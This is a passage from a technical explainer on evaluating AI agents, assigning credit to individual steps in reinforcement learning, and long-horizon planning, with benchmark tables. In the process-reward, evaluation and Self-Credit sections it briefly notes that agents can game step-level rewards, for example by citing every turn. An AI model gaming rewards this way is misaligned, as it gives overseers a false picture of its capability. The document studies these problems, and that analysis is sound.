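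Claude Opus 4.7 had the best average score, 0.739, at an estimated cost of $89.90 per task, compared with 0.663 and $16.50 for GPT-5.5. The gap between the strongest and weakest models was 0.237 when the researchers averaged the three attempts, but 0.122 when they counted only the best one. The weaker models could often find a good solution, but less consistently. The researchers ran these tests in June and July 2026, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since.

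To examine the process, Li and colleagues had agents save a version after each round of work and keep a journal. They then calculated three scores from the grader's results and the build records, without using a language model as a judge:

- Solution framing is high if the agent reaches a good result early. Later failures don't reduce it.
- Execution measures how reliably changes run and give correct output, with a deduction for build errors.
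- Feedback control measures how much of its best result the agent keeps to the end, and how well it recovers when a change makes things worse.

| Model | Average result | Solution framing | Execution | Feedback control | Share of best score reached in first round | Scored rounds per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.739 | 0.612 | 0.967 | 0.920 | 53.4% | 11.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.663 | 0.555 | 0.958 | 0.858 | 45.3% | 10.1 |
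| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.652 | 0.555 | 0.889 | 0.920 | 83.7% | 2.5 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 0.572 | 0.478 | 0.888 | 0.928 | 58.4% | 5.4 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got similar results in very different ways. Gemini reached most of its final score in the first round and then made few more attempts. GPT-5.5 started lower and improved over about ten rounds. Yet their solution framing scores are identical, so this measure can't distinguish a strong opening idea from steady improvement.

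It is also an imperfect measure of planning. The score depends on the quality of the saved versions, so an agent with an excellent plan would still score low if its code were clumsy, and one that simply knew the standard trick for speeding up a certain kind of program would score high. Such knowledge probably contributed a lot to the scores, since the agents mostly adapted or combined established techniques. The researchers examined the best solution for each model and task, 252 in all, and classed only three as new approaches.

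The feedback control score has a different weakness. Gemini scores well partly because it made few changes that could go wrong. When a change did make the result worse, Gemini earned only 32% of the available credit for recovering, compared with 71% for Opus. The main score alone makes the two models look equally good at handling setbacks.

The process scores are still more informative than a ranking. In tasks that involved training or improving models, agents nearly always produced working changes but had trouble keeping their gains. In CUDA tasks, which involve programming graphics processors, they struggled to find effective changes. A lab would need different training data for each problem. However, Chen and colleagues warn that labs may train agents on step-level signals that rest on the same assumptions about progress as the evaluations. A model could then improve on both without getting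 better at the work.

### Model or harness

In the main comparison, Li and colleagues ran every model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. This kept the harness constant but may have favored Opus, because Claude Code is built for Anthropic's models. The researchers therefore reran Opus, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code in OpenCode, an open-source harness, and also ran GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code in their makers' own harnesses.

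The best score from three attempts changed by at most 0.035 for any model. Average scores changed more, with GPT-5.5 gaining 0.019 in its own harness, about a quarter of its gap to Opus, and Kimi gaining 0.055. The ranking of the three models did not change. This suggests that the choice among good harnesses mainly affects consistency.

All of these harnesses help an agent manage a long job. In Claude Code, for example, agents created an average of 3.6 items per attempt with the task-tracking tool and updated the list about six times. So the comparison doesn't show how well the models would keep track of a plan without such a tool.

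Another experiment suggests adding the right support can matter more. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 revise the harness for LongCat-2.0, Meituan's own model, over four rounds, using three tasks. The revised harness included instructions to work out what the grader rewards, try a bigger change when progress stalls, and restore the best version before finishing. LongCat's average score rose by 0.12 on those tasks and by 0.06 on other tasks of the same type, with no clear gain on unrelated types. Because these instructions supply some of the strategy and self-checking, the final score doesn't measure the model's abilities alone.

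### Testing one ability at a time

To isolate an ability, an experimenter has to vary it and hold everything else fixed, including the starting state, tools, budget and grader. The tasks should be new to the model, and each condition needs enough repeated attempts to distinguish a real difference from ordinary variation.

Li and colleagues came close to this in a test of whether agents use what they learn during a task. They stopped each attempt near its midpoint and continued it in two ways, once with an agent that kept its experience and once with a fresh agent that had the same half-finished solution but not the conversation, the saved notes or the comments in the code. They then compared the next version that each agent produced. Experience raised the average score of six of the seven models, by between 0.036 for Opus and 0.145 for LongCat. Kimi's average was 0.013 lower with experience,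 mainly because a few incomplete versions scored zero.

Even here, the erasure removed the agent's familiarity with the code as well as its lessons about what works. The fresh agent had to figure out the code before changing it, and the researchers counted only its first new version. The gain could therefore come partly from not having to reread the code, as well as from experience.

In a second test, agents received written lessons from a different task they had already done. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average rose by 0.093, and its attempts that scored zero fell from 13 out of 57 to none. Its lessons stressed checking constraints and rolling back bad changes. Gemini's average fell by 0.017. On one task, Opus spent six rounds applying a caching trick from its notes, which only slowed the program down. So this test can measure both how good the lessons are and how well the model judges when they apply.

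To test planning, researchers could give the same agent several plans for one task, each written by a different model, and compare the results. A capable agent may notice that a plan is bad and replace it, which would make all the plans look equally good, while a weak agent might fail with even the best plan. Researchers would therefore need to check how closely the agent followed each plan and repeat the test with agents of different strength. To test self-evaluation, they could show different models the same finished work, some of it subtly wrong, and ask which pieces are ready to submit.

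## Assigning credit to single steps when only the result is graded

Suppose the calendar agent's repair attempt takes 50 turns. It finds the right file, reproduces the crash and writes a correct fix, but at turn 30 it overwrites a settings file that another part of the program needs, and the final tests fail. If four of the eight attempts in its group succeed, GRPO gives this attempt an advantage of −1. All 50 turns get the same −1, so the update discourages the 49 good turns as strongly as the one that overwrote the settings file.

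Credit assignment means working out which steps caused a result, and it gets harder as attempts get longer. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) reviews 69 papers on the subject and reports that agent attempts typically take from 10 to more than 100 turns. In one SWE-bench set-up, attempts averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

These errors average out over many attempts, but more slowly as attempts get longer. In a simplified case, the final score is the sum of equal, independent contributions from every turn. With five turns, each accounts for 20% of the variation in the score. With 50, each accounts for 2%, and the variation from the other 49 is noise when measuring its effect. The number of attempts needed to detect an effect of a given size then grows roughly in proportion to the number of turns.

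*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a second weakness. GRPO compares every turn with the group's average result, which reflects the chance of success at the start of the task. If that chance is 50% and rises to 95% once the agent finds the faulty line, typing in the routine fix still earns as much credit as finding the line.

### What a step's credit should measure

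Ideally, a step's credit is the change it makes to the chance of success. Let V(s) be the expected final reward from state s, and Q(s, a) the expected reward after taking action a in that state. The advantage of the step is:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

If the calendar agent had an 80% chance of success before it overwrote the settings file and a 10% chance afterwards, that step has an advantage of −0.7. A step that barely changes the chance of success, such as reading the documentation, has an advantage of about zero.

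The most direct way to measure a step's effect on the result is to save the state before it, try different actions from there, and finish the task several times after each. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for agents that answer questions by searching, since such an agent can reach the right answer despite redundant searches. But eight continuations from each of 50 turns would mean 400 extra runs to analyse one attempt. The saved copy also has to include everything that affects the result, such as running processes, and many environments don't allow that.

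Without such a copy, researchers may not be able to tell from the written record whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with an example that one can picture as a server that has a hidden fault half the time. The agent happens to restart the server exactly when the fault is present, and it always succeeds. One explanation is that restarting always works and leaving the server alone works only when there is no fault, so restarting raises the chance of success from 50% to 100%. Another is that leaving it alone always works and restarting works only when there is a fault, so restarting lowers the chance from 100% to 50%. Both cases produce the same records. Zhang therefore treats estimates of credit that take less computation as proxies unless researchers check them against reruns.

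### Learned value functions

Researchers mostly compare these less demanding methods in two small simulated worlds. ALFWorld is a household described in text, where an agent types commands such as "go to", "take" and "clean" to reach goals such as putting a clean sponge on a cart. WebShop is an online store where the agent searches a catalogue, opens product pages, selects options such as size and colour, and buys an item. The attempt counts as a success only if the item meets every requirement. Most experiments allow 30 or 50 actions in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop.

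PPO's second model, called a critic, predicts V(s) at each point in an attempt. If its prediction drops sharply at turn 30, that turn gets most of the blame. A critic can predict V(s) for states no other attempt has reached, which many of the newer methods can't do.

However, a critic about the same size as the agent takes a lot of memory, and it has to learn from the same sparse results. Until it has seen enough of them, its predictions may be badly wrong. On ALFWorld, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 54.4% when trained using PPO with a critic, far below the 72.8% it scored with GRPO. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 80.4% with PPO and 77.6% with GRPO, a difference well within the variation between runs.

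### Comparing attempts that pass through the same state

Group-in-group policy optimization (GiGPO), which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2025, does without a critic. It looks for states that several attempts at a task have in common, then compares what happened after each attempt left that state. Each visit gets a discounted return G, which is the final reward reduced slightly for every further step the agent needed. The step's advantage uses the mean and standard deviation of the returns from that state, and GiGPO adds it to the ordinary GRPO advantage:

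A = A<sub>attempt</sub> + ω × (G − mean<sub>s</sub>) / standard deviation<sub>s</sub>

The constant ω sets the weight of the step-level part. If several agents are in the same kitchen holding the same cold mug, and those that go to the microwave succeed more often than those that go to the table, GiGPO reinforces going to the microwave. The method needs almost no extra computation because it reuses attempts that GRPO has already collected.

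The method needs repeated states. These are common in a small household, but two coding agents that have each made a dozen edits will rarely have identical files. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) therefore also compares similar states, weighted by how close they are in meaning. This could fail in software, where a one-character difference may decide whether a program runs. Even identical screens can hide different states, for example when one server has a fault and the other doesn't.

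GiGPO can also reward luck as if it were skill. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ALFWorld in which eight attempts reach the same state. Seven take action A, and six of those succeed. The other takes action B and happens to succeed. If we ignore the discount, each success gets a step advantage of +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. Action A therefore averages −0.05, while action B gets +0.38 on the evidence of a single attempt.

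This gets more common as training goes on, because the agent comes to choose the same action most of the time in each state and tries the others only occasionally. Li and colleagues found that the share of shared states with such lopsided evidence rose from 9% to 28%, and that rewards swung up and down late in training. To correct for this, they first pull the estimate for a rarely tried action towards the state's average. They then scale the step credit by the share of the variation in results that is explained by the choice of action rather than by what happened later. In the example, the choice between A and B explains only about 2% of the variation, so B's step credit drops from +0.38 to about +0.03.

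With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised success from 87.5% to 92.7% on ALFWorld and from 64.6% to 71.9% on WebShop. GiGPO still trailed by 3.9 points with ten attempts per task, so more attempts alone did not fix the problem. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) independently proposes much the same remedy and reports consistent gains with three models. The objection that denser credit can mislead is therefore correct for the original GiGPO, but giving unreliable comparisons less weight removes much of the problem.

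### Using the outcome in hindsight

Another family of methods looks back from the result. Hindsight credit assignment policy optimization (HCAPO), the method of Tan and colleagues, adds the successful outcome to the model's prompt after the attempt and measures how probable each action now is. In theory, the credit depends on a ratio:

ρ = h(a | s, outcome) / π(a | s)

Here π is the action's original probability and h is its probability given the outcome. An action that becomes more likely once the outcome is known gets extra credit. HCAPO multiplies ρ by the discounted reward, compares the result with the group's average and adds it to the GRPO advantage. The model only scores text it has already written, so the calculation takes about 8% of training time.

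| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 90.8% | 65.0% | 72.8% |
| HCAPO | 87.0% | 91.4% | 68.5% | 73.8% |

HCAPO does about as well as GiGPO without needing repeated states, but it depends on the model's ability to recognise in hindsight what mattered, which Tan and colleagues consider a limitation for small models. Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026) note in *RELACE* that HCAPO also departs from its own theory, because it divides by the average hindsight score across the attempt instead of the original probability π. A routine action that was always likely can therefore look important. They instead score each action with and without the outcome, and compare the results among attempts that share a state.

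Both methods multiply the hindsight ratio by the reward, so if a failed attempt earns zero, the product is zero at every step. For the calendar agent's failed repair, the methods then can't distinguish the mistake at turn 30 from the other 49 turns.

*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) assigns blame to individual steps within failures. If each action always leads to the same next state, and the chance of success depends only on the current state, then by Bayes' rule the hindsight ratio equals the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it. GraphHCA uses the logarithm of that ratio as the step's reward. Overwriting the settings file, which cut the chance of success from 80% to 10%, would get a reward of log(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1.

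To estimate these chances, GraphHCA merges all the attempts at a task into one map of states. Successful end states count as 1 and failed ones as 0. Each earlier state gets the average value of the states that followed it, slightly discounted so that detours lower the value. A failed attempt can then earn credit for the part of its route that it shared with successful ones. Zhu and colleagues report gains of up to 24.6 points over GRPO on ALFWorld. But GraphHCA relies on repeated states as much as GiGPO does, and it gives no step credit at a state that appears only once.

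### Step scores from another model

Process reward models score individual steps directly. In mathematics, people can mark each line of a solution as right or wrong, and the reward model can learn from those marks. For agents, such labels are more expensive and harder to define. A search that finds nothing may still rule out a wrong theory, so an annotator would have to understand the whole task to mark it fairly. A reward model trained on one kind of task may also score steps in unfamiliar tasks badly. And once step scores count towards the reward, an agent can learn to get high step scores without getting closer to the goal.

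Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, avoided labelling by using an existing model called JEV. It is a decision model, which answers a question with a choice or a score instead of text. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, for 150 updates, each with 16 tasks and eight attempts per task. After every attempt, JEV received the goal and the record of actions and observations, but not the reward, and gave each action a score s between 0 and 1. The training advantage was:

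A = A<sub>GRPO</sub> + 0.5 × (s − average score in the group)

The researchers gave JEV either the whole attempt or only the part up to the action, and asked it either whether the action had helped achieve the goal or whether the task would succeed.

| Training signal | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Final result only (GRPO) | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Up to the action: will the task succeed? | 79.0% | 67.7% |
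| Up to the action: did it help? | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Whole attempt: will the task succeed? | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Whole attempt: did it help? | 82.9% | 71.4% |

The choice of question mattered most when JEV was given the whole attempt. Asking whether the task will succeed then has the same answer for every action, so the scores add little information beyond the final result. On recorded attempts, JEV scored actions that completed a subgoal only 0.05 higher than actions that changed nothing when asked this question, compared with 0.36 higher when asked whether the action had helped.

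When JEV acts as the agent, it completes only 42.9% of the ALFWorld tasks. It tends to do the easy part of a task first, such as putting a mug away before heating it. When it scores steps instead, seeing the rest of the attempt partly corrects this tendency. In one attempt, JEV gave opening the microwave a score of 0.20 when the record stopped there and 0.76 when it had the whole record. Even with the whole record, it wrongly scored putting the cold mug in the cabinet (0.60) above going to the microwave (0.50).

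JEV's scores cost between $22 and $30 per training run. With them, a model with 7 billion parameters reached 83.8% on ALFWorld and 73.6% on WebShop, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO.

### How far to trust small test worlds

Liu and colleagues took their GRPO figures from the GiGPO paper instead of running GRPO themselves, so part of the gain may come from differences in set-up. The comparison among the four versions with JEV is more reliable. In that comparison, the right question added 13.6 points on ALFWorld when JEV saw the whole attempt. The researchers tested each trained agent three times, which measures variation in its behaviour but not variation between training runs.

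The usual GRPO baseline may also be too low. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a control in which the same 1.5-billion-parameter model is trained only on the outcomes of whole attempts. It reached 85.9% on ALFWorld, more than the 82.9% that Liu and colleagues got with JEV's help. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the control could train for up to 300 updates and the researchers reported its best checkpoint. But longer training alone might close much of the gap that researchers attribute to better credit assignment. Published ALFWorld scores for GiGPO with this model range from 86.7% to 93.3% depending on the software version and settings, a wider spread than many of the claimed improvements.

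The gains also tend to be smaller for larger models. JEV's scores added 10.1 points on ALFWorld for the smaller model and 6.2 for the larger one. The remedy for lucky actions added 5.2 points for the smaller model but only 1.1 for the larger one, partly because GiGPO had already reached 90.8% with the larger model, which left little room for improvement.

Chakrabarti and Indurthi list GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model, at 86.0% on ALFWorld from prompting alone, but at only 25.3% on WebShop, where small trained models pass 70%. WebShop scores probably depend heavily on learning how one artificial store works. Step-level credit could still help frontier models a lot, because their tasks are longer, which should make coarse credit a bigger problem. But Zhipu trained GLM-5's agent skills with a single score per attempt, so a strong agent doesn't require step-level credit.

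### Credit from the agent's own summaries

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tested credit assignment on longer tasks and a somewhat larger model. The researchers trained agents to answer hard research questions by searching a large collection of documents. When an agent's context fills up, it writes a summary and continues from that. Self-Credit has the agent cite the numbers of the turns that supplied the important evidence, and uses these citations to decide which turns get extra credit.

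An agent could exploit this by citing everything, so Self-Credit checks the citations against other attempts at the same question. It matches searches that return much the same documents, then multiplies the advantage of each cited turn by a weight:

- In a successful attempt, a cited turn normally gets extra credit. It gets more if at least two successes and no failures cite a matching turn, and no extra credit if any failure cites one.
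- In a failed attempt, a cited turn gets a stronger penalty if at least two failures and no successes cite a matching turn.

Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark was 47.0% with Self-Credit, 41.4% with the strongest competing method, 36.9% with summaries but no step credit, and 33.3% with GRPO. The test had only 83 questions, so Self-Credit's lead over the strongest competing method is about five questions, although Yin and colleagues averaged over three runs.

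Removing the cross-checking lowered the 8-billion-parameter version's accuracy from 40.6% to 28.9%. Removing only the extra penalty for failures lowered it to 26.5%, and the agent searched excessively without committing to an answer. Replacing the agent's citations with random ones, while keeping the cross-checks, lowered it to 32.5%.

GiGPO's results on these tasks were mixed. On BrowseComp-Plus, it beat GRPO with the 32-billion-parameter model but scored slightly lower with the smaller one. On GAIA, whose questions require web browsing and other tools, it reached only 13.3% with a small Gemma model, compared with 34.3% for GRPO. In a simulated household, by contrast, GiGPO adds about 14 points.

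Self-Credit solves only part of the original problem. Its weights are never negative, so they can change the size of a turn's advantage but not its sign. If the calendar agent fails because of turn 30, the update still discourages the other 49 turns.

### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation replaces the final grade with a teacher model. The student makes its own attempt, and the teacher, given the same history, calculates how likely it would have been to write each token that the student wrote. *Muted Distillation* (2026) gives the advantage of the token y<sub>t</sub> after history h<sub>t</sub> as:

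A<sub>t</sub> = log π<sub>T</sub>(y<sub>t</sub> | h<sub>t</sub>) − log π<sub>S</sub>(y<sub>t</sub> | h<sub>t</sub>)

π<sub>T</sub> is the teacher's probability and π<sub>S</sub> the student's. Say the student begins a command that will overwrite the settings file, with a probability of 0.5 for the decisive token. If the teacher's probability is 0.05, the advantage is log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3. At a sound step where the teacher's probability is 0.9, it is log(0.9/0.5), or about +0.6. So the 49 good turns no longer share the blame for the bad one.

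Averaged over the student's choices, this advantage is the negative of the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

D(π<sub>S</sub> ‖ π<sub>T</sub>) = Σ<sub>v</sub> π<sub>S</sub>(v | h) log [π<sub>S</sub>(v | h) / π<sub>T</sub>(v | h)]

The sum runs over every token v that could come next. Training reduces the divergence, which penalises the student most for giving high probability to tokens that have low probability under the teacher. Some versions use only the token the student generated, and others use the student's most likely tokens, such as the top 16 in *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026).

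A language model assigns a probability to every token, so the teacher can score a whole attempt without writing anything or waiting for a test result. This provides a training signal even when every attempt in a group fails, a case in which GRPO provides none. Because the student learns from its own attempts, it also gets guidance in the situations its mistakes create, which a collection of the teacher's best trajectories may never include.

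The teacher must already have the skill, because its probabilities are the only target. Once the student matches them, every advantage is zero, whether or not the student completes the task. If the student finds a better fix that has a low probability under the teacher, training discourages it. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) stresses that the teacher's scores also have to be reliable on the student's attempts. These attempts may contain half-finished edits that a good teacher would never have made.

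The teacher's score also doesn't measure what a step led to. A token can be exactly what the teacher would have written and still start a plan that fails. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) points out that the teacher scores each token without information about how the attempt ends. JEV's judgments improved when its input included the later steps, which standard on-policy distillation doesn't give the teacher.

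Labs therefore use on-policy distillation mainly to pass on skills that a model already has. DeepSeek uses it to train a single student from its specialist models. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a version with several teachers, in which each task goes to the teacher for its subject. Zhipu used the method throughout *GLM-5*'s successive stages of reinforcement learning, on reasoning, agent work and general tasks, so that the model would not forget earlier skills. At both labs, the teachers' skills came largely from reinforcement learning, where someone still had to decide which steps to reward.

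## Long-horizon planning

Planning means choosing an action for its later consequences. For example, the calendar agent writes a test that reproduces the crash before it edits any code, so that ten commands later it can check whether its fix worked. Carrying out a plan is a separate skill, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls execution. An agent can know what to do at every step and still fail a long task because it got one step wrong. An outcome reward is zero whether the plan was bad or a step was carried out incorrectly, so it doesn't distinguish which skill the agent needs to improve.

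### How errors compound

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. Its chance of completing t steps is then p<sup>t</sup>. The number of steps H at which its success rate falls to s is:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For even odds, s is 0.5. At 99% accuracy per step, H is 0.693/0.01005, or about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it is about 693.

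| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising a model's per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would barely change its score on a single-step benchmark, but it would let the model finish tasks ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that progress can look slow on short tests while the length of task a model can finish grows exponentially.

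The formula's assumptions are strict, though. Agents can notice and repair mistakes, and one that repaired nine out of ten without taking extra steps would turn 99% accuracy into the equivalent of 99.9%. Steps also differ in difficulty, so a job with 700 routine commands and one hard design decision depends mostly on the decision. The formula also assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout the task, but Sinha and colleagues found that it often changes.

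### Following a plan that someone else supplies

To test execution alone, researchers gave models a dictionary that mapped five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The sequence of words was the plan, so the model only had to carry it out.

Most of the open-weight models tested, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters, were almost perfect on the first turn when answering without reasoning. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Under the formula, that corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95% per turn. Looking up numbers and adding them were each easy alone, but the models had trouble when they also had to keep the total up to date.

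Accuracy also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the models' earlier answers so that some histories were entirely correct and others contained a chosen share of errors. Smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1 even with a correct history, so length alone was part of the problem. Accuracy also fell as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Language models learn in pre-training to continue a text consistently with what came before, so another mistake is a plausible continuation of a text full of mistakes. Larger model size reduced the effect of length but not of errors. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but still got worse as the error rate rose.

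Reasoning models did not have this problem. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. The researchers suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation, or the set-up may have helped by removing the reasoning from earlier turns, so that the model approached each turn afresh. Telling a model to check its previous total did not fully solve the problem, because the checks used up context and contained errors of their own.

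Reasoning also increased the number of steps a model could carry out in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. None of the models managed more than about six steps without reasoning, but with it Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps. Long sums are a lenient test because a model could in principle add many numbers in parallel, but the researchers saw a similar improvement when each step multiplied two small matrices.

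These models all date from 2025 or earlier. The strongest agents now reason before they act, so the collapse within 15 turns is weak evidence about them. METR's time horizons have also grown many times over since GPT-5, although METR's tasks require planning as well as execution. Self-conditioning, however, may not have gone away. Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot now keep a model's earlier reasoning in its context during long tasks, which removes one of the two conditions that may have protected the Qwen3 models.

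Self-conditioning may also matter outside the arithmetic test. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of agents on more realistic benchmarks and judged that something similar had happened in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. These percentages reflect the researchers' judgment, not experimental results.

### Planning in worlds with known training data

People outside a company can't easily tell where its commercial model's planning ability comes from, because they don't know what text the model was trained on. In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on data they had generated.

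The researchers built three crafting worlds, called Fantasy Alchemy, Livestock Farming and Electronic Assembly. Each has 4,000 named items in 200 categories, arranged in five levels, with recipes for making higher-level items from lower-level ones. The agent receives a target item and a stock of materials, a few of which are useless. It has up to 20 turns, and on each one it combines some materials and finds out what it has made, if anything. The prompt gives each item's category but not the recipes, which the agent must have learned in training.

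Short tasks take one to five steps, middle tasks six to eight, and long tasks nine or more. The models have about 100 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Each test had 480 tasks of each length, made from new combinations of familiar items, and allowed eight attempts per task.

The researchers first compared training examples that contained only actions with examples that also contained written reasoning, which worked backwards from the goal. For instance, a Star Elixir requires a Ruby Matrix and a Unicorn Matrix, neither of which is in stock. A Ruby Matrix requires Nymph Gel, which requires two materials that are in stock, so the agent should combine those first. Writing out this reasoning before acting raised average success on short tasks from 89.5% to 98.9%, on middle tasks by 39.3 points, and on long tasks by 45.8 points. The models that learned only actions mastered their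 training tasks sooner, but their success on new tasks levelled off at a lower rate.

Men and colleagues attribute the 45.8-point gain to an internal world model, which predicts what each action will produce. But the written reasoning also showed the model how to search for a plan, so prediction can't explain all of the gain.

### Short tasks did not teach long ones

In these worlds, a model that had learned every recipe needed for a long task could not chain them together. After training only on short tasks, it had a pass@8 of 93% on those tasks, 0.8% on middle tasks and 0% on long ones, even though the short tasks included parts of the longer ones.

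A few longer examples made a large difference. Adding 5% of the available middle-length examples raised pass@8 on middle-length tasks to 52%. But the improvement hardly extended to tasks longer than those in the training data. Even with all the middle-length examples, pass@8 on long tasks was only 2.7%. Adding 5% of the long examples raised it to 11.5%, and adding half raised it to 78.5%. Using all of them brought no further gain.

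The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Average success on middle tasks fell from 88% to 42% when the researchers added the first 5% of long examples, then returned to 88% with half of the long examples. Variation between training runs may explain this swing. The failure of short-only training is much too large to be explained by such variation, but a model of this size, trained only on crafting, may also be unusually bad at combining what it has learned. A large language model, by contrast, is trained on millions of long documents with many kinds of structure.

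Poor examples hurt performance most on long tasks. Men and colleagues mixed good planning patterns with bad ones, in which the model skipped the reasoning and combined whatever items were available. When bad patterns made up two-thirds of the mixture, the model still solved some short tasks but almost no medium or long ones.

### When GRPO helps

The researchers then applied GRPO to three of these models, rewarding only the final result. They trained each model in Fantasy Alchemy alone, in separate runs on short, middle and long tasks, and tested it in all three worlds. For comparison, they ran on-policy distillation. The table shows the percentage-point change in average success across all worlds and lengths.

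| Bad patterns in the original training data | Success before | GRPO on short tasks | GRPO on middle tasks | GRPO on long tasks | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | +0.1 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −1.7 to −1.1 |
| Half | 26.1% | +10.0 | +13.5 | +12.3 | +15.1 to +16.6 |
| Two-thirds | 15.2% | +7.4 | −0.3 | −1.6 | +18.4 to +18.9 |

GRPO was unnecessary when the original data contained only good patterns. The model trained on that data already planned properly, and Men and colleagues attribute its remaining errors to gaps in its knowledge of particular recipes. Each recipe matters in only a few tasks, so different tasks pull the model in different directions. They argue that GRPO's small updates are badly suited to teaching so many separate facts, which supervised fine-tuning teaches better.

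GRPO worked when half the patterns the model had learned were bad. The model sometimes planned and sometimes collected materials at random, and because planning succeeded more often, the reward made it more common. The improvement extended to the other worlds because the same way of planning works in all of them. After GRPO on middle-length Fantasy Alchemy tasks, success on middle-length tasks rose from 9.7% to 31.3% in Livestock Farming and from 5.3% to 20.6% in Electronic Assembly. Men and colleagues interpret this as GRPO selecting a pattern the model had already learned.

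When two-thirds of the patterns were bad, GRPO worked only on short tasks. The model almost never completed a middle or long task, so GRPO had hardly any successes to learn from, and those few could also reinforce bad actions. Training with GRPO on short tasks still helped, but mostly with other short tasks, and success on long tasks remained below 1%.

Distillation, which doesn't need the student to succeed, still worked. The setup favoured distillation because the teacher solved every task, and no lab has such a teacher for frontier problems. GRPO also preserved more variety. In the half-and-half case, it raised pass@8 by 9 to 11 points, compared with 2 to 4 for distillation.

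These experiments suggest that rewards can make a model plan more consistently if it already plans some of the time and sometimes succeeds. Sorting good planning from bad was probably easier here than in real work, because the bad patterns had distinctive wording. In a real coding attempt, a sensible plan and a poor one may look similar until the tests run.

### When a perfect teacher makes the student worse

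Many tasks have more than one good solution. The researchers trained a second teacher that also solved every Fantasy Alchemy task, but with different recipes from the ones the student knew. With this teacher, the student's success on middle-length tasks fell from 13.0% to 6.1%. With a teacher that used the student's own recipes, it rose to 42.2%. The mismatched teacher improved the student early in training, when the student was learning the teacher's general way of planning. Later, training broke down as it pushed the student to replace its recipes with the teacher's and treated the student's valid steps as mistakes.

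Labs that combine specialist models by distillation, as DeepSeek and Zhipu do, could run into a similar conflict. Men and colleagues tested this by distilling specialist teachers, one for each world, into a single student one after another. If the teachers shared a way of planning, learning from one could help the student in every world. In one experiment, the Fantasy Alchemy teacher could not solve any Livestock Farming tasks, yet learning from it raised the student's success on middle Livestock Farming tasks from 34.9% to 52.6%.

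The researchers then made some planning patterns lead to wrong actions in particular worlds. As long as one pattern remained safe in all three worlds, the student learned to use it and ended with about 90% success on short tasks in each. When the researchers removed that pattern from the student's training data, each new teacher led the student to adopt a pattern that failed in another world. After the third teacher, success on short Fantasy Alchemy tasks dropped from 90.0% to 15.6%.

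### Planning a trip

The TravelPlanner benchmark is closer to real work. An agent receives a request for a trip, uses six tools to look up flights, accommodation and other details, and writes an itinerary. The itinerary has to make sense (it can't include invented hotels, for example) and meet requirements such as a budget. It succeeds only if it passes every check.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on 1,198 successful trajectories from a DeepSeek model, then trained it with GRPO on about 1,000 other requests. They compared four rewards. The first added up partial scores for each kind of requirement, the second gave credit only for meeting whole categories of requirements, and the third rewarded only complete success. The fourth gave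 partial credit early in training and rewarded only complete success by the end.

| Success on 1,000 test requests | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| After fine-tuning | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| GRPO, partial credit | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| GRPO, whole categories | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
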